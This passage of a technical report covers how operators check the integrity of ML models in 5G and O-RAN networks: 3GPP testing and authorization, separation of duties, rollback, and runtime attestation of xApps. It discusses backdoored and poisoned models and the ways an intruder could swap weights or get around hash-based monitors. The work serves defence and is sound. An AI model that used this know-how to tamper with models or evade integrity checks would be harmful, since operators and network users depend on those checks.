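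The data came from the Colosseum emulator and covered two versions of the xApp, one rewarded for high bitrates and the other for short buffers. The bitrate version had too few records, so the researchers used a generative model to bring them up to 10,000. The tree predicted the slice correctly 82% of the time for the bitrate version and 91% for the buffer version, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Most of the difference between the two versions came from broadband users, whom the tree identified almost perfectly in the buffer version.

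These accuracy scores measure how easy it is to tell the slices apart, so they don't show that the xApps operate robustly, although Soundrarajan and colleagues take them as a sign that they do. If an xApp always gave broadband users too few resources, those users would be very easy to recognise, and a tree trained on its records would score well. The researchers set out to ask whether the xApp's decision was adequate for the slice, but none of the reported scores measures that. They acknowledge that the tree checks consistency and offers no formal guarantee.

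An error rate of 18% is also high for an alarm. If the tree checked one user at every decision, it would be wrong about 2,600 times an hour even when nothing was wrong with the model, so the operator would have to average many predictions before reacting. Averaging has some promise. When the trigger in the poisoned slicing xApp starved a phone of resources, that phone probably stopped looking like a broadband user, and a run of wrong predictions might have revealed the backdoor. But this works only once the trigger has fired, so before deployment the tree can help only if somebody happens to set the trigger off in a simulator.

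### What 3GPP specifies

TS 28.105 lets the operator's management system request a test of a trained model and receive a report of its performance. The specification's example metrics include accuracy, precision and F1 score (which combines precision with the share of true cases found). It also covers joint tests of models that work together, which is useful when one model's forecast feeds another's decision. A model that does not perform well enough goes back for more training.

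3GPP standardises how to request a test and report the result, and sets no pass mark. That seems reasonable, since an error that is tolerable for energy saving may not be for handovers. But its example metrics are all averages over the test data, and a model can have an excellent average while breaking a rule it must never break. The operator and vendor could probably agree to report the number of violations as a metric of their own. If they want adversarial search or formal verification, they would have to write those into the contract too.

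Repeated testing on the same data can also make it more likely that a bad model passes by luck. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, a vendor that retrains and tests 20 bad versions has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of getting at least one through. The operator should keep some test data that the vendor never sees, and use it only once.

### Models split between two vendors

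None of these methods works properly on only half of a model. In learned CSI compression, the code that the phone's encoder sends has no meaning apart from the decoder trained to read it. Suppose the encoder sends one of four codes and, after retraining from a new random start, swaps the meanings of 01 and 10. The new encoder works perfectly with a decoder trained alongside it, but the old decoder gets every CSI report that uses either code wrong, even though both vendors can show flawless test results.

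Testing an encoder requires choosing a decoder to pair it with. If the phone maker supplies the decoder, the encoder will pass with one it may never work with in service. If each base-station vendor supplies one, the test is realistic, but the number of tests multiplies. Six encoder versions and four decoder versions make 24 pairs, each new encoder adds four more, and real networks contain many more phone models than that. A decoder fixed by the standard would need only one test per encoder and is probably the most workable choice. However, a good score with it is only indirect evidence of how the encoder will perform with a vendor's own decoder, which may be larger or trained on other data.

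The same problem is worse for formal verification. VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new format for writing properties, can describe a property that involves more than one network, so an engineer could in principle check whether the decoder always reconstructs the channel to within a stated error. However, the tool would need both sets of weights on one computer, and the vendors regard those as trade secrets. A neutral laboratory could hold the weights under contract. Without one, the operator can keep a list of the encoder and decoder versions that have passed together, and fall back to the conventional codebook when a phone reports a version that is not on the list.

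## Who may fetch, replace or use a model

Premise 4 is that only authorised parties have changed the model since its approval. 3GPP has a detailed procedure for deciding which network functions may obtain a model. It does more to prevent theft than to prevent replacement, so an operator has to add its own controls on who may change a model.

### Separate rights

"Access to a model" can mean several things. Suppose the operator trains the traffic-steering xApp's model in the SMO and runs it on the near-real-time RIC.

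| Right | Who needs it | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Supply training data | Base stations, and phones through them | Poison the model |
| Join a training group | Participants in federated learning | Send bad updates, or learn about other participants' data |
| Store a model | The training system | Leave an untested model where others will fetch it |
| Fetch a model | The RIC | Copy the model and study it |
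| Replace a model | The system that releases approved versions | Change every forecast in the network |
| Run a model | The xApp | Try inputs until one flips a decision |
| Act on the output | The xApp | Move phones into full cells |

No party needs every right over a model, but a single account with read and write access to a shared model store can store, fetch and replace models. Even the right to fetch, which changes nothing, is a risk because an attacker with a copy of the weights can search offline for inputs that produce wrong decisions, and then create those conditions in the live network.

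### How one function obtains a model from another

Annex X of 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G system* (2026) sets out the procedure for the core. It relies on the Network Repository Function (NRF), which registers core functions in a directory and issues access tokens. For example, vendor B's AnLF might need a load-prediction model from vendor A's MTLF.

1. The MTLF registers with the NRF. For each kind of analytics it supplies an *interoperability indicator*, which is a list of the vendors that may retrieve its models. The AnLF registers under vendor B's identifier.
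2. The MTLF may store the model in the ADRF, the shared repository, with a list of the functions that may retrieve it. If it sends no list, only the MTLF itself can retrieve the model.
3. The AnLF asks the NRF for a token, giving its vendor identifier and the kind of analytics it needs.
4. The NRF checks that vendor B is on vendor A's list for that kind of analytics. If so, it issues a signed token.
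5. The AnLF presents the token to the MTLF, which authenticates the AnLF, verifies the token and selects a model. If the model is in the ADRF, the MTLF adds the AnLF to the list there. The ADRF accepts this change only from the MTLF that stored the model.
6. The MTLF replies with the model's identifier and either a file address or the identity of the ADRF.
7. If the reply names the ADRF, the AnLF gets a second token from the NRF and presents it there. The ADRF verifies the token, checks that the AnLF is on the model's list, and returns the file address.
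8. The AnLF downloads the file and decrypts it if necessary.

The token follows OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting programs limited access. According to 3GPP's *13.4 Authorization of NF service access*, it must identify its issuer, its holder, the function or type of function it is for, the service it covers and its expiry time. A token for model retrieval also specifies the kind of analytics. The receiving function verifies the NRF's signature and then checks that the token is meant for it, covers the requested service and has not expired. The holder may reuse the token until it expires.

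The list in the ADRF limits each model to named functions, because a token for a whole service is too broad. 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) pointed out that 3GPP's existing authorisation scheme worked at the level of services, resources and operations. A function with permission to use the ADRF's retrieval service might therefore have obtained any model in it.

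3GPP notes that an MTLF cannot verify a vendor identifier itself and relies on the NRF to do so. Anyone who can register a function under a vendor's name can therefore get the models meant for that vendor, so control over registration is as important as control over the model store.

### Passing a model on

3GPP's *6.2A Procedure for ML Model Provisioning*, a Release 18 text, excluded sharing between MTLFs. Annex X now has rules for an MTLF that requests a model, and they include a second check, because an MTLF can pass the model on to others. If P is the supplier's list of permitted vendors, v is the requester's vendor and Q is the requester's own list, the NRF requires

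v ∈ P and Q ⊆ P

Suppose vendor A permits vendors B and C to use its models, while B permits C and D. An AnLF from B could get A's model because B is on A's list. But an MTLF from B could pass the model on to D, which A has not permitted, so the NRF refuses the MTLF's request. To get the model, B's MTLF would have to drop D from its list for that kind of analytics.

When an MTLF requests a model on behalf of an AnLF, the AnLF sends the MTLF a signed assertion of its own identity, which the MTLF forwards with its request. The NRF checks both functions and names both in the token. Without this step, a function that could not get a model directly could obtain it through a more privileged one.

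These checks control who receives a model, but they cannot stop someone from copying the file afterwards. If vendor A removes vendor B from its list, B's functions cannot get a new token, but they keep the models they have already downloaded.

### Protection against theft and against replacement

The 3GPP study describes two threats to stored models. An unauthorised function might retrieve one, or a compromised ADRF might expose the algorithm and sensitive data to outsiders. Both threaten a vendor's secrets. The study doesn't list an intruder replacing a good model with a bad one among the threats to stored models, but its general requirement to protect models between producer and consumer could cover that too.

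The storage rules also emphasize secrecy. The ADRF holds the model in encrypted form unless the MTLF and ADRF are part of the same system, from the same vendor and in the same security domain. 3GPP leaves the encryption method to vendors and does not specify how they distribute the keys.

Encryption gives some protection against replacement, depending on the method. With authenticated encryption, which detects changes, an intruder who can write to the ADRF but has no key cannot produce a new file that decrypts properly. The intruder can still replace this month's encrypted model with last month's, which will decrypt without an error. If several functions share one key, any of them can also create a file that the others will accept. A vendor's signature on the model solves the shared-key problem, and the operator's own list of currently accepted versions solves the problem of old files being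 reused.

If the MTLF's reply in step 6 contains a file address, the AnLF skips the second token and the ADRF's check of the list. 3GPP leaves the download itself to the implementation, so unless the file server makes its own checks, anyone who learns the address may be able to download the model. One of the 2023 study's nine proposals for model retrieval and sharing involved addresses that work only once. Annex X does not require them, but an operator could ask its suppliers for them. It should also ask whether the server authenticates both ends of the connection during the download.

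The biggest gap for premise 4 is that the procedure has no approval step. When an MTLF retrains a model, every check on the new version succeeds even if nobody has tested it. The token names a kind of analytics rather than a particular version, and it contains no hash. These kinds are broad. In 3GPP's *4.5 Nnwdaf_MLModelProvision Service*, for example, "NF load" covers the load on network functions in general. An operator that wants to approve each version has to make the AnLF reject any file the operator has not signed or listed.

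### Data going in and predictions coming out

Under 3GPP specifications, core functions also need a token to supply data for analytics or to request the results. A phone doesn't need such a token, because its reports arrive through the ordinary radio connection. Connections between functions use TLS, the encryption used by secure websites, with certificates at both ends, unless the operator protects the network by other means.

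Many requests for data go through a coordinating function, which collects measurements once and distributes them to the functions that need them. If the source of the data checked only the coordinator's permission, any function that could reach the coordinator could get data it had no right to. 3GPP therefore has the requesting function send a signed assertion of its identity, as in the case of an MTLF acting for an AnLF. However, an NRF from Release 16 or earlier checks only the coordinator, so the coordinator must decide whether the requester may have the data. An operator with equipment of different ages may wrongly believe that the NRF checks the requester as well.

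For roaming, the operator can list which analytics each foreign network may receive. The function that answers foreign requests checks the list and can restrict or anonymise the results. 3GPP leaves the method to the implementation.

### Admission to a federated training group

When several NWDAFs train a shared model, one MTLF acts as the server and the others as clients. Each registers its vendor and its role with the NRF, and each client also lists the vendors it will work with for each kind of analytics. The server finds suitable clients through the NRF and requests a token. The NRF checks that the server's vendor is on the client's list. The client verifies the token before training begins and may apply its own stricter rules.

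The 3GPP study had called for both the server and the client to be authorised. An unauthorised server could use up a client's computing resources, train its own model on the client's sensitive data, or infer details of that data from the updates. An unauthorised client could damage the shared model or leak it. In the final procedure, only the server needs a token. 3GPP treats the client's authorisation as implicit, because a client can join only if the server selects it.

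The admission procedure seems acceptable for keeping out unauthorised clients, but it makes the quality of the group depend entirely on which clients the server selects. A client's registration gives its vendor, role and kinds of analytics, none of which shows whether its data are sound. The procedure also doesn't limit the number of clients from one vendor. Suppose the server relies on a median to resist poisoning, and six of ten clients run the same vendor's software. An attacker who compromises that software controls the median without getting any unauthorised client admitted. The server can reduce this risk by capping each vendor's share of the group, or by combining each vendor's updates into one before taking the median.

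### Positioning models and outside companies

Release 19 extends the procedure to the Location Management Function (LMF), which calculates where a phone is. An LMF that needs a positioning model registers its vendor identifier and then follows the same steps as an AnLF. 3GPP's *TR 33.784* (2024), a draft study, listed a separate authorisation mechanism for the LMF among its candidate solutions. The resulting standard uses the existing procedure instead, so any weakness in it also affects positioning.

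Depending on regional rules and the operator's policy, the LMF may have to check that a user has consented before data about their phone is used to train a positioning model or monitor its performance. Locating the phone with a finished model requires no consent beyond the subscriber's ordinary location privacy settings, so a subscriber can allow this while refusing to let the phone's data be used for training or monitoring.

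Release 19 also covers *vertical* federated learning, in which the participants hold different data about the same phones. An operator might have a phone's signal history, while a video company has records of how often playback froze. They can train a joint model without exchanging these records. An outside company takes part through the Network Exposure Function (NEF), a gateway that checks its requests. The NEF must not reveal the identifiers of the operator's internal functions, and it can replace internal subscriber identifiers with external ones.

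Checking which vendors may work together is optional in vertical learning but compulsory when NWDAFs form an ordinary group. This is backwards for security, because vertical learning is the case that admits outsiders. The gateway's checks partly make up for this, but an operator should probably turn on the optional check as well. If the operator asks an outside company to join as a client, that company decides whether to accept under its own policy, which the operator may not be able to inspect.

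3GPP's *TR 33.786* (2026), another draft study, considers model access and group membership for a separate AI/ML enablement service. One of its candidate solutions reuses existing mechanisms.

### O-RAN's controls on applications

O-RAN uses much the same tools. Systems on its interfaces present certificates to each other before they exchange data, so an impostor cannot pose as a base station or a RIC. IPsec protects the E2 interface between the near-real-time RIC and the base-station units, and Groen and colleagues found that the delay it adds is small enough for even the fastest xApps. TLS protects the link that carries policies to the near-real-time RIC. Applications use OAuth tokens to call the platform's services.

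These controls work only if the permissions behind them are narrow. Under the principle of *least privilege*, an application gets only the permissions it needs for its task. If the traffic-steering xApp serves 30 cells, it needs to read load and signal strength in those cells and order handovers between them. It does not need to change which neighbouring cells may receive handovers, although O-RAN's interfaces make that possible. It also does not need to control slices or access the thousand other cells the operator may run.

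Permission to write data can be as dangerous as permission to send commands. If xApps on a RIC share a database, and the slicing xApp can overwrite the load measurements that the steering xApp reads, an attacker who compromises the slicing xApp can also control which cells phones connect to, without changing the steering model's file.

Vendors have a reason to request more permissions than their xApps need, because a missing permission causes a visible failure and an unnecessary one doesn't. The operator can find the unnecessary ones by comparing the permissions it granted an xApp with those the xApp used over a month. If it granted twelve kinds of operation and the xApp used three, the other nine are candidates for removal. Some may be needed only for rare events, such as a failed base station, so the vendor should have to explain each one before the operator withdraws it. Running the xApp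 through those events in a simulator would test the explanation.

### Separating those who train from those who approve

The operator cannot use certificates and tokens to check whether the right people made a decision. If one engineer can train, approve and install a model, anyone who steals that engineer's password can change the network.

*Separation of duties* divides these steps. The training team can write new models to a staging area but not to the store from which the RIC loads them. A different team checks the provenance record and test results and approves the exact hash. The release system then copies only files with approved hashes to the store. An attacker has to compromise both teams or the release system. The underlying accounts have to be separated as well, because an administrator with full access to both the staging area and the store can bypass these checks.

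Frequent retraining makes this process harder to do well. Twenty models retrained every week produce 1,040 new versions a year, or about four per working day. Reviewers who approve four nearly identical versions a day will probably stop reading the reports. A more sensible arrangement would be for a program to approve routine versions that pass fixed tests and for people to review the exceptions. The separation must then cover the approval program too. If the training team can edit the program's thresholds or see its held-out data, the team is in effect approving its own work.

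A useful log records every change to a model:

- the old and new hashes
- who requested the change and who approved it
- the test report that the approver relied on
- which cells or functions received the new version, and when

The log should be stored where the model store's administrators cannot edit it, ideally in a form where deleting an entry leaves evidence. It should also record changes to permissions. Otherwise an intruder could grant an account the right to approve models, approve a bad one and then withdraw the right, and the log would show only an apparently normal approval. The log should include refused requests too, because a function that repeatedly requests models it is not permitted to fetch is either misconfigured or compromised.

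### Rolling back

When a new version goes wrong, the operator usually wants the previous one back at once. A fast xApp makes thousands of decisions in half an hour, so waiting for a second person to approve the rollback could do real damage. One reasonable rule lets a single engineer on duty restore a version that is still on the accepted list, but requires the full process for anything new.

The list of accepted versions is essential for rollback because an old version still passes every signature check. Someone who knows of a backdoor in version 6 and has the right to roll back could otherwise reinstall that version. When the operator discovers a serious flaw in a version, it must remove that version from the list as well as from service.

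An old version may also have stopped working without anyone tampering with it. If a base-station update changed the units of a measurement after version 6 left service, version 6 will receive inputs on the wrong scale. The operator has to restore the old version's scaling and configuration files along with its weights, and change the reference value used in attestation. For a CSI compression model, restoring an old decoder may require phones to restore the matching encoder. It is therefore worth testing the previous version on current data whenever a new one goes live, to confirm that it still works as a fallback.

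Rolling back the model does not reverse what it has already done. If an rApp's faulty model has sent bad policies to twenty RICs, the operator has to withdraw those policies separately, and the quickest way to find them is the log of which RICs received which policies.

### An authorised application under an attacker's control

All of these checks establish that the sender of a request has permission to make it. An attacker who takes over the steering xApp can still pass them, because the xApp's certificate is genuine, its token is valid, and it is allowed to send the commands. In its 2023 study, 3GPP acknowledged that trust in a core function can become invalid even after successful authentication and authorisation. It gave misconfiguration and corrupted internal data as causes, so this can happen without an attack.

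Narrow permissions limit how much of the network an attacker can reach. A compromised xApp restricted to handovers among 30 cells can disrupt those cells and perhaps their neighbours, while the same xApp with control of a thousand cells could disrupt service across a city.

Short-lived tokens limit how long the attacker can continue only once the operator has told the token issuer to refuse the xApp. Until then, the attacker can keep renewing the token with the xApp's own certificate. Even after the issuer starts refusing, a token already in use may keep working until it expires, because a receiving function can verify it from its signature and contents without consulting the issuer. At one command every 100 ms, a token with five minutes left allows up to 3,000 more commands, and one with an hour left allows up to 36,000. A short lifetime also limits how long a thief can use a stolen token.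 In the general 3GPP procedure, comparing the token's named holder with the sender's signed assertion of identity is optional, so an operator should not assume that a stolen token will be rejected.

Renewing tokens often adds little load. A thousand functions that each renew one token every five minutes make about three requests a second. The bigger drawback is that the network then depends on the token issuer. If the issuer fails for ten minutes, every five-minute token expires and the functions can no longer call one another. The operator can run a backup issuer, or give read-only permissions somewhat longer lifetimes and keep the shortest lifetimes for permission to replace a model or command a base station.

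Neither measure protects against abuse of a permission that the application needs. The steering xApp must be able to move phones, so an attacker who controls it can use a fresh token to move them into full cells within its 30-cell area, and no request will be refused.

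## Checking that the running model is the approved one

Premise 5 is that the running model is the approved one. Signatures and access controls protect the model file until the RIC loads it. After that, an intruder who gets into the traffic-steering xApp can change the copy in memory without changing the file, so the operator needs evidence from the running system.

### Three roles and a fresh challenge

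*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, provides the usual vocabulary for attestation. It separates three roles. The *attester* produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* compares the evidence with reference values and issues a result. The *relying party* uses the result to make a decision. If the steering xApp is the attester, a module in the RIC can be the verifier, and the RIC function that forwards handover commands can be the relying party. That function might forward commands only from xApps that passed their last check.

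Separating the last two roles helps in a network with equipment from several makers. Each maker's hardware may sign evidence in its own format, but the verifier can translate all of it into one kind of result.

An attacker could record a correct answer, change the model and replay the answer. To prevent this, the verifier sends a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that it uses only once, and the attester includes the nonce in what it signs. The signature is therefore newer than the nonce, but the attester may have computed the measurement long before. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at start-up and signs the stored hash with each new nonce. If a weight changed later, the signed hash would stay the same, so the system relies on protected hardware to keep the weights from changing.

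Birkholz and colleagues also require the software being measured to be isolated from whatever measures it. Otherwise, an intruder in the xApp could cause any hash to be reported.

### The gap in O-RAN's specifications

Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026), in *rApp/xApp Attestation*, reviewed eight documents from the O-RAN Alliance's security working group:

| O-RAN document | What it contains on rApps and xApps |
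|---|---|
| Security requirements | Registration, identity and permission to use interfaces |
| Application lifecycle study | Hash checks at run time as a potential requirement, but no mechanism, because of doubts about feasibility |
| Threat model | Compromised applications as a major risk, with no run-time defence |
| Test specification | Tests of package signatures, tokens and secure removal |
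| Zero-trust study | Further security controls around both RICs |
| SMO study | Threats from compromised or misbehaving rApps |
| Near-real-time RIC study | Safeguards when the operator installs an xApp |
| O-Cloud study (the computing platform under the RIC) | A recommendation to attest virtual machines and containers, at launch and in use |

None of the eight recommendations gives the RIC a procedure for checking a running application. The O-Cloud recommendation comes closest, but measuring the container at launch would not cover weights that the xApp downloads later.

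### A prototype that hashes a running xApp

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a procedure that uses existing hash functions and O-RAN interfaces:

1. The SMO sets how often the RIC checks each xApp and what to do after a failure.
2. The RIC's attestation module sends the xApp a random seed.
3. An agent inside the xApp hashes the xApp's executable memory together with the seed and returns the result.
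4. The module computes the same hash from a stored reference copy and compares the two.
5. The module reports the outcome to the SMO.

The xApp cannot store an answer in advance, because each seed produces a different hash. For the same reason, the RIC must keep the whole reference copy, not just its hash.

Alimohammadi and colleagues built this check for xApps on FlexRIC, a near-real-time RIC platform, and tested it with an xApp of about 10 MB on a desktop processor. They ran 50 rounds with each of four hash functions: SHA-256, SHA-512, SHA3-256 and BLAKE2b. A complete check took less than 40 ms on average with every function, excluding the first round, which took 3 to 4 ms longer. SHA-512 took roughly twice as long as SHA-256, and SHA3-256 was the slowest. They recommend SHA-256 for frequent checks.

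A 40 ms check takes longer than the fastest xApps have to make a decision, but it runs outside the control loop. An earlier version of the prototype checked every five seconds. At that interval, a 40 ms check would occupy a processor core for at most 0.8% of the time, and checking fifty xApps would take up to 40% of a core. Alimohammadi and colleagues have not yet tested many xApps at once or a heavy radio workload. They also didn't test an rApp, reasonably assuming that its slower control loop makes timing easier.

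An xApp that acts every 100 ms makes 50 decisions between checks if the checks are five seconds apart. An intruder who knew the schedule could change the code after one check and restore it before the next, so the RIC should vary the interval at random.

The prototype detected both changes to existing code and new code injected into executable memory. It did not detect changes outside the memory it measured.

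The two successes depend on an agent that has not been tampered with. The agent runs inside the xApp, so an attacker who can rewrite the xApp's code may also be able to rewrite the agent to hash a clean copy kept elsewhere in memory. The three test cases don't include this attack. Alimohammadi and colleagues mention timing checks as a possible addition, but hashing a clean copy takes about as long as hashing the original. It would be better for the RIC platform to read the xApp's memory from outside. This would add no new assumption, because their threat model already trusts the platform.

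### Changed weights behind an unchanged program

Judging by its design, the prototype probably cannot detect a changed model, but Alimohammadi and colleagues did not try replacing one. The agent hashes only memory that the processor may read and execute, and skips writable memory because its contents can change legitimately. Programs normally load weights as data, either into writable memory or into a read-only region that isn't executable, and the agent measures neither. An intruder could replace every weight in the steering xApp's model, and the RIC would still report the xApp as intact. An intruder could also change the scaling factors, or the predicted load at which the xApp starts moving phones, without being detected.

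Alimohammadi and colleagues name learned xApps as a difficult case because their memory and settings may change legitimately. But the weights of a frozen model don't change during inference, so their hash stays the same even though they sit in writable memory. The RIC could therefore measure the weights separately.

This would take very little time for a small model. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier prototype, in which a check took about 0.67 ms per megabyte. It also includes an LSTM with 131,076 weights for detecting falsified measurements. At four bytes each, those weights occupy about half a megabyte, so checking them would add about 0.35 ms.

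Machine learning software may rearrange or convert weights as it loads them, so the hash of the weights in memory can differ from the hash of the file. The operator could take the reference hash from a clean copy running on the same software and hardware. An attacker might also leave the approved weights in place as a decoy and make the program use a different set, so the check has to cover the settings that determine which weights the program uses.

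Hashing all of a large model at every check is slow. In *AttestLLM* (2025), a protected environment periodically checks a few layers of a running language model. If an attacker has changed one of 32 layers and each round checks four at random, the chance of missing the change is 7/8 per round and about 7% after 20 rounds. Hashing on the GPU is faster, but Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation of the result as a future capability. That attestation depends on Intel technology for linking protected virtual machines to accelerators.

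Some writable memory has no stable hash. *Walma* (2026) uses a trained classifier to judge whether snapshots of such memory look corrupted. On a RIC, this classifier would be a second learned model for the operator to assure.

### Security chips

Software's report on its own integrity is weak evidence, so many attestation systems start from hardware. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that stores measurements and signs them with a key that software cannot extract. When a server starts, the firmware measures the boot loader by hashing it before running it, and the boot loader does the same for the operating system. The operating system can then hash programs and files as it loads them. The TPM takes no measurements itself, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, so the measurements it signs are only as reliable as the software that supplies them.

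If the operating system also hashes the weights file, the operator gets evidence of which version the xApp loaded. This would show whether the xApp had restarted with last month's model, but not whether the model was later changed in memory.

Ordinary updates can cause false alarms. *PRA-TLS* (2026) discusses Keylime, an open-source attestation system that uses TPMs, and cites an experiment in which unexpected operating-system updates made attestation fail. The experiment also found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection.

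*Closing the Visibility Gap* (2025) describes TPMs as increasingly common in radio networks, while Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that operators cannot assume all commodity servers have the same security hardware. Both claims are plausible. An operator with a mixed fleet could run its most powerful xApps only on servers with TPMs, but it would then have fewer servers to move them to when one fails.

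### Protected processors and GPUs

A trusted execution environment can now enclose a whole virtual machine. In Intel's version, TDX, trusted firmware measures the virtual machine's components at startup, and the hardware helps produce a signed report. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts the link to it. An administrator of the host server then cannot read or alter the weights.

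*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. Protection reduced the speed of large language models by about 1–3% with well-tuned software, but by 30–40% with standard software in some configurations. It reduced training speed on eight GPUs by 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, did not measure how long attestation or start-up took.

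Protection affects small telecom models differently. Asad and Grunseid found that each task the processor sends to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer under protection. A model that needs ten such tasks per decision would take about 0.12 ms longer, or 1.2% of a 10 ms limit. Many xApp models are small enough to run without a GPU, which avoids this delay.

These environments protect the model from outsiders, but not from an attacker who gets in through a flaw in the xApp itself. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that existing systems attest only the starting configuration, so an attacker can replace the weights after the measurement. They cite known flaws in widely used machine learning libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow.

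Their system, EVOLVE, has a compiler step that sends almost every memory write through a monitor, along with every function call whose destination is not fixed in advance. The monitor keeps a status bit that starts at 1 and changes to 0 if anything else interferes with the requested operation. A hardware-signed report then ties the status bit to hashes of the input and the output. With EVOLVE, each request took 1.07 times as long for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network. The LSTM above takes 0.15 ms per inference, so even doubling that would leave most of a 10 ms limit free.

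The vendor would have to recompile the xApp and its libraries to use EVOLVE. The prototype runs on Intel TDX, although EVOLVE's design avoids features specific to one chip maker. EVOLVE does not cover physical attacks, which matters more for a server in a roadside cabinet than for one in a guarded data centre.

An operator can use attestation to stop an unapproved system from running the model. The operator encrypts the weights and releases the key only to an environment that has passed attestation. ETSI's platform specification covers decryption tied to particular hardware, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. If the verifier fails, however, restarted xApps cannot load their models.

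### Proofs of a single output

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a stated model produced a stated output without revealing the weights and without relying on a chip maker. The party running the model first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. It then turns the calculation into a large set of equations and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes far longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) attributes this partly to the equations' whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are not designed for, and partly to the need to account for every intermediate value.

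The figures below come from different machines. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports the one for VGG-16, and Xia and colleagues report the rest.

| Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | One image | 2.2 s |
| GPT-2, a small language model | One inference | 21.8 s |
| Language model with 13 billion weights | One pass over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) | About 13 minutes |
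| Language models with 3 to 13 billion weights | One fine-tuning step | 2 to 4 minutes |

Proving has become much faster. An older system took 67 minutes for GPT-2, according to *NanoZK* (2026). But adding processors doesn't always help. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one GPT-2 prover got no faster beyond 16 threads on a 192-core machine.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold such proofs, and rated the technique as still needing research and development. That rating concerns the largest models, so it may not apply to an xApp. But according to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), general-purpose proving takes 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as long as the calculation itself, which would be 15 to 150 seconds per decision for the 0.15 ms LSTM. A specialised prover should be much faster, but may still be too slow for a decision every 100 ms.

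Proofs are more useful when an outside company hosts the model and the operator cannot inspect the weights, as with some agents built on language models. Xia and colleagues list one company's claim that it can prove 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single GPU. If the claim is true, proofs could become practical for such agents, but its source is the company's blog post, which has not been peer reviewed.

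If the operator holds the xApp's model file, it can check the running model by rerunning its decisions. A separate machine runs the approved model on the recorded measurements and compares its decisions with the commands that the base stations received. At 0.15 ms each, an hour's 36,000 decisions take 5.4 seconds to rerun, so the operator can check every one. This would catch altered weights, a decoy set or a changed threshold once any of them altered a command. The operator should record the data outside the xApp, because a compromised xApp could falsify its own log. The replay also needs any internal state the model carries from one decision to the next, and the comparison must allow for rounding differences. Neither xApp prototype tried this check, which detects a bad command only after the xApp has sent it.

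### A new reference value every day

All the hash checks above need a known-good value, but a model that the operator retrains every day has a new hash every day. Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to accept a single reference value, a range or a set. A range doesn't work for hashes, because nearly identical models have unrelated hashes. With a set, the verifier can accept both the old and new hashes while the operator is distributing a new version and some sites are still running yesterday's model.

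The operator should add the new hash to the set before releasing the model, and remove the old one after the last site has switched, unless it is keeping that version for rollback. If the new hash arrived ten minutes late, checks every five seconds would produce 120 false alarms for each xApp. A policy that isolates an xApp after repeated failures could then shut that xApp down at every site because of the operator's own update.

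Keeping separate reference values for parts that change at different rates also helps. The server maker can supply values for the firmware, the vendor for the xApp's code, and the operator for the weights. The draft standard *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common format for values from manufacturers, distributors and device owners.

Nobody can calculate the hash of tomorrow's model in advance. A second machine could repeat the training and compare results, but *OVIG* (2026) explains that exact replay is difficult in training systems optimised for speed. For a small load forecaster, the operator could probably accept slower training, use one processor core and a fixed random seed, and get the same hash twice. Two teams could then train the model independently and accept the new hash only if both got it.

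When exact replay isn't practical, the training system has to supply the hash. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs the training, records hashes of the dataset and the finished model, and signs the record. Its prototype signs everything with one key, so anyone who stole that key could sign a record for any model. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses protected hardware to attest the model's architecture, the dataset, the training settings and the result.

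With such a record, the operator can approve the way of making the model instead of approving each set of weights by hand. The verifier would accept weights w if a signed record shows that:

- an approved training program produced a file with hash h(w)
- the data came from approved sources
- an approved test program ran on that same file, and the results met the pass mark

The reference values for the training and test programs can stay fixed for months, while h(w) changes daily. This is probably the most workable approach for a model retrained every day. It makes the daily data checks and tests more important, because nobody reviews the model afterwards.

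An operator that doesn't trust the training system's record can check parts of the training. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), each record ties the weights before and after an update to the data used, and a checker replays a random sample of updates. If the checker replays 1% of them, it has a 95% chance of catching a trainer who falsified 300 updates but only a 1% chance of catching one who falsified a single update. Limiting how far one update may move the weights would make a single false update less useful. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check that recomputes selected parts and allows for small rounding differences. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are too slow for daily use on large models. At two minutes a step, proving 1,000 fine-tuning steps would take about 33 hours.

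In federated learning, participants' devices can attest that they are running the approved training program. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) tested this on Raspberry Pi computers and found a moderate increase in running time. Attestation would expose a base station that replaced the approved program, but not one that ran it on false measurements.

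Testing time limits how often the model can change. If the tests take two hours on one machine, an operator that retrains hourly will fall further behind with every version unless it tests several versions in parallel. Protected hardware may also add delay, since *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study in which swapping models took longer in protected mode.

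## Telling drift from tampering in operation

An approved model that nobody has altered can still start making bad forecasts because the network changes. Premise 6 is that conditions still match those tested and that the inputs are accurate. When forecasts go wrong, the operator needs to know which part of the premise has failed, because retraining is the usual remedy for changed conditions but makes the problem worse if the inputs are false.

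### What can change

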